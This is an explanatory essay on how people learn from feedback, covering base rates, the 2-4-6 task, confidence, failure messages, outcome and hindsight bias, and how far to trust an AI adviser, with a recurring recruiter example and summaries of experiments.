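Feedback added 2 points when the base rate was close to half and 23 when it was low. The researchers repeatedly told all the participants the base rate. Those who received only this number still predicted far too many rearrests, but seeing outcomes one at a time corrected this error.

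Even with feedback, people did worse than they would have by always answering "no". They may also have improved only by predicting rearrest less often, without getting better at telling defendants apart. Someone who cannot tell which defendants will be rearrested, and who predicts rearrest for a share *q* of them, will be right in 0.89 − 0.78*q* of cases. Reducing *q* from 37 to 8 per cent would raise that person's accuracy from 60 to 83 per cent.

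Lin and colleagues reported how well people ranked offenders by risk only for the participants who got no feedback, because people who get feedback change how they use the scale over time. The study therefore can't show whether feedback improved ranking. The researchers suggest that regular reports on past predictions could stop judges from overpredicting crime, but that improving how they rank defendants might be harder. Judges seldom get such reports, and they can't learn whether someone they kept in custody would have offended if released.

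After feedback, the people predicting violent crime and the observers looking for blast cells both gave the rare answer less often. This change looks like an improvement in one study and a hazard in the other mainly because of how the researchers counted errors. In the crime study, the accuracy score counts missing a violent offender and wrongly labelling a harmless person dangerous as equally bad. A court might consider one of these errors worse, and would then have to decide how many errors of the other kind it would accept to avoid one.

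Where misses are the more serious error, people could practise on cases in which targets are common. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Wolfe in which such practice made people more willing to report a target in the next set of trials when it included feedback, but had no reliable effect without it. An employer could also add targets to ordinary work by planting test cases with known answers.

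## How people test their beliefs against outcomes

The observers in the blood-cell experiment judged the cells they were shown. Outside the laboratory, people often choose which cases to check based on what they already believe. A recruiter who thinks that former athletes make good salespeople will probably hire a few and see how they do. This is a positive test, a check on a case in which she expects the outcome her hypothesis is about, here good sales. Hiring someone who has never played a sport would be a negative test.

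### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote other sets of three numbers, and he told them each time whether the set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

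A student who guesses "even numbers rising by two" when the true rule is "any rising numbers" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit the true rule, as will every other set that fits the guess. The student can find the mistake only by trying a set that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, and learning that it fits the true rule. Trying 6, 4, 2 would not help, since both the guess and the true rule exclude it.

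Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement, after trying an average of eight sets of three numbers. Another 22 announced a wrong rule after trying fewer than four sets on average, and 15 of them had not tried any set that conflicted with their stated reasons. More than half the time, students who had just learned that their rule was wrong chose a next set that still fitted it. One student announced that the middle number was the average of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount, and then that the same number was added each time, which are nearly the same rule in different words. Wason compares this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on a mistake in the wording.

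Wason concluded that few intelligent adults spontaneously try to refute their beliefs. He acknowledged, though, that the students may have been used to number puzzles with only one accepted answer.

### When positive tests find mistakes

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that positive tests (trying cases that fit one's guess) failed in Wason's task because the true rule was so much broader than the rules people guessed. In their view, people should run the tests most likely to prove them wrong, which are often positive tests.

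Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would become top sellers. The recruiter's rule picks 100 applicants, but only half of them would become top sellers.

| | Would become top sellers | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Fit her rule | 50 | 50 |
| Do not fit her rule | 50 | 850 |

The result has a 50 per cent chance of contradicting her rule if she hires someone who fits it, but about a 6 per cent chance (50 in 900) if she hires someone who does not. On average, she would need two positive tests to find a mistake, or 18 negative ones.

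In general, let *t* be the share of applicants who would become top sellers, *h* the share who fit the rule and *o* the share who do both. Then

chance that a positive test exposes a mistake = (*h* − *o*) / *h*

chance that a negative test exposes a mistake = (*t* − *o*) / (1 − *h*)

When the rule picks out as many people as there are top sellers, *h* equals *t* and the numerators are equal. Positive tests are then better than negative tests by a factor of (1 − *t*) / *t*, which is 9 when *t* is 10 per cent. The two kinds of test are equally good when *t* is 50 per cent, and negative tests are better when *t* is higher.

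The advantage of positive tests can also disappear at a low base rate if the rule is too narrow. Suppose the recruiter's rule picks out only 50 people, all of them future top sellers. Positive tests will never reveal an error in her rule, while negative tests will do so about 5 per cent of the time. The same problem arises in Wason's task, where the rule people test is too narrow.

The recruiter who hired 20 of 100 applicants at random, when 80 of the 100 would have succeeded, was even worse off. She could see that 20 per cent of her hires failed, but not that 80 per cent of the people she rejected would have succeeded. People who see outcomes only for the candidates they accept therefore miss more of their mistakes when most candidates are good than when few are.

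When luck affects outcomes, a single unexpected result no longer refutes a rule. Klayman and Ha show that the value of a test then depends on how far its error rate exceeds the best possible rule's. If the best way of choosing 100 applicants would still include 20 who did not become top sellers, a positive test of the recruiter's rule has an excess error rate of 50 − 20 = 30 points, and a negative test has one of just over 3. Positive tests are still nine times as informative as negative ones, but she now needs enough hires to tell a 50 per cent failure rate from a 20 per cent one.

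Positive tests reveal bad choices but not the good people a rule has missed. A firm may care more about bad hires, but a clinic screening for a dangerous infection has to worry about the cases it misses. An efficient way to find missed cases is to start with known examples and check whether they fit the rule. In the table, half of all top sellers do not fit the recruiter's rule, so checking a few top sellers would soon expose the problem. She would have to check people hired by others, because everyone she hired fit the rule.

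A positive test is useless if the answer would be the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. Klayman and Ha describe experiments in which people trying to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer that question in much the same way. When later studies offered better questions, people mostly chose informative ones, though they still preferred questions to which "yes" would support their hypothesis.

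### Thinking of an alternative

A small change in labels made the 2-4-6 task much easier. As Klayman and Ha recount, Tweney and colleagues told people in 1980 that each set was either "DAX" or "MED", instead of saying whether it fit a rule. DAX meant increasing numbers and MED meant everything else. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated MED as a rule of its own and ran positive tests of it too. A positive test of MED can serve as a negative test of DAX, so people came across the sets that exposed their mistake.

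Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, found that students consistently sought disconfirming evidence when they only had to assess a hypothesis, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with it. People may therefore find it harder to think of an alternative than to look for evidence against an idea. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998), in *Selective hypothesis testing*, trace a wide range of errors to testing hypotheses selectively, but conclude that in many situations doing so is efficient and leads to satisfactory judgments.

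The missing alternative is often a cue the person has never considered. Klayman (1988), in *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments*, uses "cue discovery" to mean identifying new valid cues and adding them to one's mental model of a task. Most of the multiple-cue experiments skipped this step by showing people the cues. A technical report, *Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, argues that discovering and checking cues is critical to real expertise. It contrasts its results with the usual finding that people use information poorly when chance is involved.

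If half of the recruiter's former athletes sell badly, she knows that her rule is poor but not what to add to it. She could look for other differences between those who sold well and those who sold badly, such as experience of selling to businesses. But if she compares them on 40 characteristics that have nothing to do with sales, about two will pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance by luck. So she has to check any new cue on people who weren't in the first comparison.

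### A wrong idea that survives 200 outcomes

People can also hold on to a mistaken idea when they can see the evidence against it. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) asked 128 students in California to estimate the chance that a project was a success, given a test result. In each round, a computer drew one of 100 projects, of which 15 were successes. The test was right 80 per cent of the time.

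| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 successes | 12 | 3 |
| 85 failures | 17 | 68 |
| Chance of success | 12 / 29 = 41% | 3 / 71 = 4% |

Many people answer 80 per cent after a positive test and 20 per cent after a negative one. They use the test's accuracy but ignore how rare successes are, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

Half of the students knew the number of successes (15) and the test's accuracy (80 per cent). The other half knew neither figure and could learn only from outcomes. Both groups played 200 rounds and saw the test result and the true outcome after each one. A record of all earlier rounds was on the screen. Their answers did not affect the outcomes, so nobody had to deal with selective feedback.

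In the first round, 56 per cent of the students who knew the figures answered 80 and 20, and fewer than 5 per cent gave the correct answers. By the end, a typical student had seen about 59 projects with positive tests, of which about 24 succeeded. An 80 per cent chance of success would have meant about 47. Even so, a third of the students who knew the figures finished within 10 points of 80 and 20. Esponda and colleagues ran other versions of the experiment to find out why, and the table includes them.

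| What students knew or saw | Average estimate after a positive test, round 200 |
|---|---|
| Both figures | 54% |
| Neither figure | 46% |
| Both figures, and a message after round 1 if their answers were wrong | 43% |
| Both figures, and a running table of results | 44% |
| Neither figure, and a running table of results | 41% |
| Correct answer | 41% |

The informed students who did not start with 80 and 20 ended up about as accurate as the uninformed students. The figures were true and useful, and mainly hindered the students who misused them from the start.

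Those students learned as well as everybody else after receiving a single message that their first answers were wrong. The message did not give the right answer or explain the error, so it seems to have worked by making them less confident.

In another version, students could lock in their answers for all remaining rounds, but doing so did not let them leave early. Only half of the informed students chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94 per cent of the uninformed. Stopping early was not always a sign of misplaced confidence, since informed students who had not neglected the base rate stopped about as early as those who had. Those who had not neglected it may have needed fewer rounds because they could combine the figures with the outcomes.

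Esponda and colleagues used a simple model to separate confidence from inattention. In the model, a person's estimate is a weighted average of the first answer and the success rate observed so far:

estimate = (*c* × first answer + *a* × *n* × observed rate) / (*c* + *a* × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of relevant outcomes, *a* is the share of them that the person effectively takes in, and *c* is the person's confidence in their first answer, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier outcomes. For estimates after a positive test, informed students had a *c* of 4.2 and an *a* of 0.10, while uninformed students had a *c* of 2.2 and an *a* of 0.18.

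The average first answers were 64 and 60 per cent. With 59 positive tests and an observed rate of 41 per cent, the formula gives final estimates of about 51 and 44 per cent, slightly below the students' actual ones. If the informed students had paid as much attention as the others but stayed just as confident, they would have reached about 48 per cent, closing roughly half of the gap between the groups. Esponda and colleagues likewise conclude that confidence and inattention mattered about equally. This conclusion depends on their assumption that students who saw the running table took in every outcome.

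Some students carried over what they had learned to a new problem. After further feedback had brought nearly everyone close to the correct answers on the original problem, both groups received the figures for another, in which 95 per cent of projects succeeded and the test was 85 per cent accurate. A quarter of the students who had known the original figures neglected the base rate, compared with 47 per cent of those who had not. But even the better group was far off after a negative test, estimating the chance of success at 41 per cent on average when the correct answer was 77.

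The result also held in a different task, in which 130 people per group voted alongside a computer. One option paid $6. The other paid $10 or nothing, but it took effect only if both the person and the computer voted for it, and the computer did so only when it would pay $10. Voting for the second option looked like a gamble but was safe, because it always led to $6 or $10. After 99 rounds of feedback, 57 per cent of the people who knew the payoffs voted for it, compared with 75 per cent of those who had started without knowing them.

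When the researchers described the same options in a more complicated way, people who knew the payoffs felt less sure of their first choice, and 70 per cent of them eventually voted correctly. This suggests that people learn more easily from feedback when a problem looks hard than when it looks simpler than it is.

### Details that nobody records

Students in the project experiment could always check the record on the screen. In ordinary life, people may have no record of a detail they thought irrelevant at the time. A patient with persistent headaches who never suspected a food allergy may be unable to tell a doctor whether the headaches get worse after certain foods.

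Schwartzstein (2009) models this mathematically in *Selective Attention and Learning*. In one of his examples, everybody is friendly during recreation and nobody is friendly at work, and a student meets professors mostly at work.

| | At work (never friendly) | During recreation (always friendly) | Share friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 25 | 10 | 29% |
| Other people | 25 | 40 | 62% |

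A student who noticed only people's occupations would conclude that professors are unfriendly, and would become more sure of this with more encounters. If the student also noted the setting, they would see that occupation makes no difference to how friendly people are.

People in the model pay attention to a detail only if they think it is likely enough to matter. They reason correctly from what they have recorded, but they don't allow for what they left out. Their beliefs therefore determine what they record, and they find little reason in the records to change those beliefs. The student expects 29 per cent of professors to be friendly, and 29 per cent are. Schwartzstein distinguishes this from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs, because the student has not distorted any encounter.

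People who usually overlook a detail that matters will eventually learn that it does if their attention varies and they occasionally notice it. They learn faster when what they see is hard to explain without that detail. A large bias can therefore last a long time if it fits their incomplete records well.

Schwartzstein's numbers are illustrations rather than data, but there are plausible real-world cases. He cites Michael Lewis's *Moneyball*, which describes how professional baseball teams spent decades overlooking how often batters reached base through walks. Esponda and colleagues cite a 2014 study of Indonesian seaweed farmers, who kept using the wrong pod size despite ample evidence because they never examined their results in a way that would have shown that pod size mattered.

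The recruiter who gave her favourites the best sales territories could make the same mistake as the student if she recorded only test scores and interview ratings. To discover their effect, she has to record who got which territory before she has any reason to think territory matters.

### Confidence and attention to feedback

It makes sense for people to pay less attention to feedback when they already know the answer. In *Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning*, Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on how this happens, each with 25 people in the analysis. In blocks of 16 trials, participants learned which of two pictures went with a left click and which with a right click. They then saw a happy or unhappy face indicating whether they were right, though they knew this feedback was wrong a quarter of the time.

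Participants' confidence kept rising for about four trials after their accuracy had levelled off at over 90 per cent, so the researchers could study changes in confidence while performance stayed nearly the same. An unhappy face after a correct answer lowered people's confidence less late in this period than early in it. A standard model in which surprise drives learning predicts the opposite, because an unhappy face is more surprising to someone who expects to be right.

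Bayes' theorem does predict a smaller drop in confidence for people who are more sure to begin with. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of a rule and sees an unhappy face should become 44 per cent sure, while someone who is 95 per cent sure should fall only to 86 per cent. But participants discounted feedback more than this. They learned most like someone who thought the faces were right 60 per cent of the time instead of 75, who would fall only from 95 per cent to about 93.

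In the second experiment, the researchers also recorded electrical activity in the brain. A response called the P300, which they link to attention and the evaluation of feedback, was smaller when people had been more confident on the previous trial. This held after accounting for how far the block had progressed. Another response to feedback was not reliably related to confidence.

In the third experiment, participants earned 3 points for each correct answer and lost 3 for each wrong one. In half of the blocks, they could spend 2 points to see the feedback. People whose confidence levelled off later kept buying feedback for longer. When their accuracy levelled off did not predict when they stopped, although the difference between confidence and accuracy as predictors was only just significant on a one-tailed test. People who stopped buying feedback rarely started again.

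Ben Yehuda and colleagues call this loss of interest a "feature" of learning rather than a "bug", because it saves effort and protects good knowledge from unreliable feedback. That fits their task, where the rule stayed the same within each block and most people had found it before they lost interest. They did not manipulate confidence, so something else that changes during learning could explain part of the pattern. The project experiment gives better evidence that confidence plays a causal role, because a message that undermined students' confidence improved what they learned. It also shows that the same habit can hurt learning when people's confidence comes from a misleading first impression instead of earlier feedback.

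### Ambiguous outcomes

Some outcomes can be interpreted in more than one way. If a promising hire sells little in the year that the region's largest customer leaves, a recruiter who thought well of him will tend to blame the lost customer. Bhui (2022), in *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning*, suggests that this kind of confirmation bias may speed up learning by letting people fill in unclear outcomes with likely values, much as statisticians do with missing data. Participants in his experiment received only partial information about the rewards of their choices. A Bayesian model that included the bias explained their choices and stated beliefs better than more traditional learning models did. This supports the idea that people learn this way, but it is weaker evidence that the bias helps them learn better.

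People who use a belief to interpret an unclear outcome may guess the outcome correctly, but they can become too confident if they then count that guess as evidence for the belief. Suppose 70 per cent of hires from a good university succeed and 30 per cent of those from a poor one. A recruiter is 80 per cent sure that a certain university is good. One of its graduates has a year so disrupted that his results are no evidence of whether he succeeded. The chance that he did is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent, so she records him as a success. If she then treats that record as evidence, her odds that the university is good rise from 4 to 1 to more than 9 to 1, and she becomes 90 per cent sure.

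The recruiter has learned nothing, but if her first opinion was right, her belief has moved closer to the truth without waiting for another hire. If recruiters who are 80 per cent sure are right 80 per cent of the time, four in five will benefit. The fifth moves further from the truth and will need more contrary results to correct her belief. On average, the five are now overconfident by 10 percentage points.

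Like the recruiters who assumed that the applicants they rejected would have failed, they benefit only if their expectations were good to begin with. A recruiter could keep her best guess about the disrupted year but leave it out when she counts the university's successes. She could also decide which events would excuse poor sales on the day she hires someone, before she knows how well he will sell.

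## How the wording and timing of feedback change what is learned

The recruiter's firm has several ways to tell her how a hire turned out, and she would learn more from some than from others. Suppose again that she forecast sales of £400,000 and the hire sold £310,000.

| Form of feedback | What her manager tells her | What she can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare outcome | He sold £310,000 | She was £90,000 too high, for unknown reasons |
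| Right or wrong | Your forecast was wrong | She missed by more than the firm allows, in an unknown direction |
| Answer with reasons | He sold £310,000. You relied on his interview, and interviews hardly predict sales | She should give interviews less weight |
| Summary of past errors | Your last 20 forecasts were £60,000 too high on average | She should forecast lower in general, but she can't tell for which applicants |
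| Comment on the person | You are a poor judge of people | Nothing about what to do differently |

### Comments that draw attention to the self

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined decades of experiments in which people were told how well they were doing a task. CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management, counts 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants in their analysis. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, which would put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66 per cent of people without it. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance. Neither sampling error nor the difference between positive and negative feedback could explain this.

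Kluger and DeNisi's own explanation is that feedback can direct people's attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves. A recruiter who hears that interviews hardly predict sales will probably think about interviews. If she hears that she is a poor judge of people, she may think about her reputation, and Kluger and DeNisi (1998) argue that this uses up mental resources she needs for the task. In their data, feedback became less effective as attention moved from the task towards the self. They expected the largest gains when people know the task well and the feedback helps them learn, compares their work with a goal and leaves out anything personal.

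This evidence comes mainly from comparing studies that also differed in other ways. In addition, the average measures performance, which can rise because people try harder, so it doesn't show how much they learned.

### Telling people they were wrong

Even a plain "wrong" may hurt enough to stop people learning. In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach ran five studies in which 1,674 participants answered questions with two possible answers and were told whether they were right or wrong. In one version, people guessed which of two symbols in an invented script stood for an animal. Later they saw the same symbols and were asked which stood for a non-living object. Because there were only two options, either message revealed the correct answer, but people who had heard "wrong" did worse on the later test.

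In a later review, *You Think Failure is Hard?*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe a version with over 300 telemarketers, who answered questions about customer service. After hearing that they were wrong, the telemarketers did no better on the test than by guessing. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think people stop paying attention because failure threatens their self-esteem. As evidence, they report that people who heard "wrong" remembered fewer of their own answers than people who got no feedback. People also learned as much from watching others fail as from watching them succeed.

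In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (2021), Keith, Horvath and colleagues repeated the symbol task with 520 people in two experiments. In the first, some people started with 50 cents and gained 50 more for each correct test answer, while others started with $2 and lost 50 cents for each wrong one, so the same score earned the same amount in both groups. In the second, some people also saw the correct answer after each guess.

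| Version of the task | Test score after "wrong" | Test score after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Payment described as a gain | 52% | 88% |
| Payment described as a loss | 70% | 79% |
| Correct answer not shown | 62% | 86% |
| Correct answer shown | 75% | 85% |

Describing the payment as a loss removed most of the gap. Showing the correct answer seemed to narrow it too, but this change was statistically reliable only after the researchers adjusted for two personality measures. People did not learn more from failure than from success in any version.

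The gap may not reflect learning. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* argues that people who learned nothing may have just answered consistently. Suppose someone guesses that symbol A is the animal and ignores the feedback. They will choose B if later asked which symbol is the non-living object. That answer is correct if the experimenter had told them their first guess was right, and wrong if the experimenter had told them it was wrong.

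A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let *L* be the share of answers that people learn, whichever message they get. Let *c* be the share of the remaining answers in which they stick to their first guess instead of choosing at random. Then

average of the two scores = (1 + *L*) / 2

gap between the two scores = (1 − *L*) × *c*

In the first row of the table, the average is 70 per cent and the gap is 36 points, which gives an *L* of 0.4 and a *c* of 0.6. People in both groups could have learned 40 per cent of the answers and still produced these scores. The commentary also reports an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving anyone feedback.

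*Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently”* accepts that consistency can explain the results of some tasks but denies that it explains the original researchers' results. For it to do so, the paper argues, people would have to think they should stand by their first intuition even after learning something new. The finding about watching others doesn't settle the dispute, because an observer has no guess of their own to stay consistent with. The poorer memory for answers after failure is harder to explain by consistency.

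Less personal wording might help if self-esteem is the problem, but the first experiment in Gök and Fyfe's *Feedback on failure* (2022) found only a small and statistically unreliable advantage for impersonal messages. Their *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six experiments with 1,306 people. People did worse after failure whether the message referred to "your answer" or "the answer", and whether they expected the task to be easy or hard. But the disadvantage disappeared when the task followed a rule and people received a short explanation of the rule after the feedback. In some conditions, those who had failed then learned new material better than those who had succeeded.

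People in the symbol task had no reason to believe their guesses, whereas a recruiter usually thinks her forecasts are sound. *Two Failures to Replicate the Derring Effect* cites evidence that people are more likely to correct errors they made with high confidence, although it notes a study that casts doubt on this. These were errors on questions with a definite answer. When luck affects the outcome, a confident person can more easily dismiss the result.

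People may also blame the material when they learn they were wrong. In *Performance Feedback Processing Is Positively Biased As Predicted by Attribution Theory*, Korn, Rosenblau and colleagues (2016) asked 25 people to rate how convincingly actors portrayed emotions in 96 short videos. The participants then tried to name each emotion, learned whether they were right, and rated the actor again. They lowered their ratings after wrong answers and raised them after right ones. Korn and colleagues interpret this as a self-serving bias. But an emotion that someone misreads may well have been poorly portrayed, so some of the change could be reasonable.

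### Information about the task and about one's own habits

An explanation of the rule is a form of cognitive feedback. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor concluded in a 1989 review that the useful part of cognitive feedback is mainly task information, such as how strongly each cue predicts the outcome. Telling people how they were using the cues seemed to add little.

In *To thy own self be true* (Youmans and Stone, 2005), participants estimated the incomes of people who had answered a large American survey, received feedback and then made the estimates again. Information about the task made them more accurate. Information about their own habits did little by itself, but people who received both kinds improved the most. A recruiter who learns that the interview accounts for 60 per cent of her judgment can't tell whether that is too much until she learns how well interviews predict sales.

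Task information worked mainly by making people's estimates more consistent and less spread out. To see why a smaller spread helps, write *s*ⱼ for the standard deviation of the judgments, *s*ₒ for that of the outcomes and *r* for the correlation between them. Then

variance of the errors = (*s*ⱼ − *r* × *s*ₒ)² + (1 − *r*²) × *s*ₒ²

The first term is zero when the judgments vary *r* times as much as the outcomes. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000 and someone's estimates correlate with them at 0.5. The estimates should then have a standard deviation of $10,000. If they vary as much as the incomes do, the variance of the errors, in thousands of dollars squared, is 100 + 300 = 400, the same as if the person had guessed the average income for everyone. Moving every estimate halfway towards the average would reduce the error variance to 300, even though the person would be no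 better at telling who earns more.

### Comparing a choice with the best one available

An outcome can also mislead people about whether they chose well. In *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles*, Haffke and Hübner (2015) ran three experiments with 53 people in all. Each person made 960 choices between two lotteries, with the prizes and chances of winning shown on the screen. The better choice was the lottery with the higher expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. For example, an 80 per cent chance of 40 cents is worth 32 cents, while a 20 per cent chance of 240 cents is worth 48.

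In half of the pairs, the lottery with the better chance of winning had the higher expected value, and in the other half, the one with the bigger prize did. People in the first experiment received no feedback, those in the second saw what they had won, and those in the third saw a message whenever they had made the worse choice.

| Feedback | Better choices when the likelier win was worth more | Better choices when the bigger prize was worth more | All choices |
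|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| Amount won | 80.5% | 34.6% | 57.6% |
| Message after a worse choice | 78.6% | 76.8% | 77.7% |

Without the message, people mostly chose the lottery they were more likely to win and paid little attention to the prizes. Seeing their winnings didn't correct this. In the example above, the better lottery pays out only one time in five and the worse one four times in five, so someone who judges by how often a choice wins will learn the wrong lesson. The message depended only on the choice, so luck could not affect it.

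These experiments were small and used separate groups, and nobody was tested after the messages stopped. The message stayed on the screen for a second, so people could finish sooner by choosing carefully. Their quickest choices took about 600 milliseconds, compared with 400 in the other experiments, so some of the improvement may have come from people taking more care.

A firm could give its recruiter similar feedback if it had a good statistical model. Suppose the best possible forecast from the hire's application was £330,000. Then her £90,000 error divides into two parts:

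400,000 − 310,000 = (400,000 − 330,000) + (330,000 − 310,000)

She could have avoided the £70,000 by using the application better, while the remaining £20,000 was luck.

### Judging a decision by its result

Managers who lack such a comparison may judge a decision partly on luck. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it.

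The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, even though they knew everything the physician had known. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Students gave the two cases in almost half of the pairs equal ratings, partly because they remembered their earlier answers.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The effect was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not count.

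Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes relevant. A manager who doesn't know what a recruiter knew may reasonably take a disastrous hire as a sign that the recruiter overlooked a warning. People can also learn the odds for similar future decisions from outcomes. But someone who already knows that 8 per cent of patients die learns nothing about those odds from one death.

Criticism based on outcomes can teach people to avoid risks worth taking. A physician who is right to operate every time will still lose about 8 patients in 100, and may stop operating if colleagues treat each death as a mistake. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) advises reviewers, before giving feedback on a decision, to consider what information the person had when making it.

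### Remembering what one expected

Reviewers may find this hard because knowing an outcome also changes people's sense of how likely it was, which is called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. In one group, students who had not read how the war ended gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent.

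Across 24 such comparisons, reading that an outcome had happened always raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 points on average. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

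People are often right to change their minds after seeing an outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn containing an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After drawing two of each, a person might reasonably put the chance of blue at 50 per cent. If the next ball is blue, they should raise that estimate for future draws. They would show hindsight bias if they then thought that blue had seemed more likely all along. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) explains that people who don't notice how much an outcome has changed their view underestimate how much they have to learn.

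A written forecast preserves the original number, which prevents people from later remembering it as closer to what happened. Suppose a recruiter gave each of ten hires a 70 per cent chance of success, and five succeeded. Her Brier score is (0.09 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.29, worse than the 0.25 she would have got by always answering 50 per cent. If she kept no record and remembered each forecast as 11 points closer to the outcome, she would think she gave 81 per cent to the hires who succeeded and 59 per cent to those who failed. Her score from memory would be 0.19, and she would seem to have known which hires were better, although she gave them all the same chance.

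The recruiter should also write down her reasons, because after a hire fails she may remember a small doubt as a clear warning. In Fischhoff's experiment, students rated how relevant each fact had been to the outcome of the war between the British and the Gurkhas. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated its relevance 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1.

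### How soon and how often

When feedback is delayed, people have time to forget both their forecast and the details of the case. In 2003 Maddox, Ashby and Bohil found that even a delay of a few seconds harmed learning when people had to combine features in a way they couldn't easily put into words. The delay did little harm when people could learn a simple verbal rule.

*Soccer Offside Judgments in Laypersons with Different Types of Static Displays* (Wühr, Fasold and Memmert, 2015) describes two studies in which assistant referees got better at judging offside after training that showed them each situation again immediately after their decision. In another study, three weeks of training with right-or-wrong feedback improved foul decisions by both novices and expert referees. These tasks involve much less luck than hiring. A recruiter can't get sales figures for the people she hired any sooner,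 but her firm could send each person's figures with the original application and her notes, so that she sees the cues and the outcome together.

More frequent feedback isn't always better. In a 1990 study of arm movements, Winstein and Schmidt gave some people feedback after every attempt and others after only half, tapering it off as practice went on. Those who received less feedback remembered the movement better on a later test. A common explanation is that people come to rely on constant feedback instead of learning to notice their own errors. Not every experiment on movement finds that less frequent feedback helps.

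There is less reason to expect infrequent feedback to help with judgment than with movement. Someone practising a movement can see and feel what their arm did, so they can look for errors without help, but a forecaster has no comparable way to sense that a forecast is wrong. In the inflation experiments, less frequent feedback reduced bias no more than frequent feedback did, although showing people averages avoided the extra noise caused by showing them single results.

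Averages help because much of the luck cancels out. Suppose the recruiter's forecasts are £60,000 too high on average, and luck makes each hire's sales vary with a standard deviation of £100,000. She can't recognise her error from one hire. Over 25 hires, the standard deviation of the average luck falls to £100,000 / √25 = £20,000, so an average error of £60,000 would stand out. But if she hires only five people a year, that will take five years, and she may go on forecasting too high until then. Her firm could tell her sooner by pooling her results with those of other recruiters, if they make the same error.

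## Learning how far to rely on an AI adviser

Suppose the recruiter's firm gives her an AI system that predicts whether each applicant would succeed. She makes her own prediction, sees the AI's, and then decides. Her reliance on the AI is how far her final decision follows its advice. She can learn from outcomes how accurate the AI is, how accurate she is, and which applicants each predicts better. The table shows how many of 100 applicants she and the AI would each predict correctly.

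| | 60 graduates | 40 career changers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 36 | 32 | 68 |
| AI | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| The better judge of each group | 54 | 32 | 86 |

If she learns only that the AI is right 78 per cent of the time, she can't tell whether to follow it, because she might be right more often herself. Once she knows her own accuracy is 68 per cent, she can gain 10 percentage points by always following the AI. She gains another 8 points if she learns to overrule it on career changers.

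She can learn who is better at yes-or-no predictions only from the cases where she and the AI disagree, because when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If their errors are independent, they will disagree about 25 of the graduates, and the AI will be right about 22 of those. They will also disagree about 18 of the career changers, but the AI will be right about only 5 of those. If she kept a single tally, she would see the AI ahead by about 26 to 16 and might never notice that she was the better judge of career changers.

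### An assistant that is always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how accurate an AI is. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answer after each conversation. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

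In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
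|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: conversation | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
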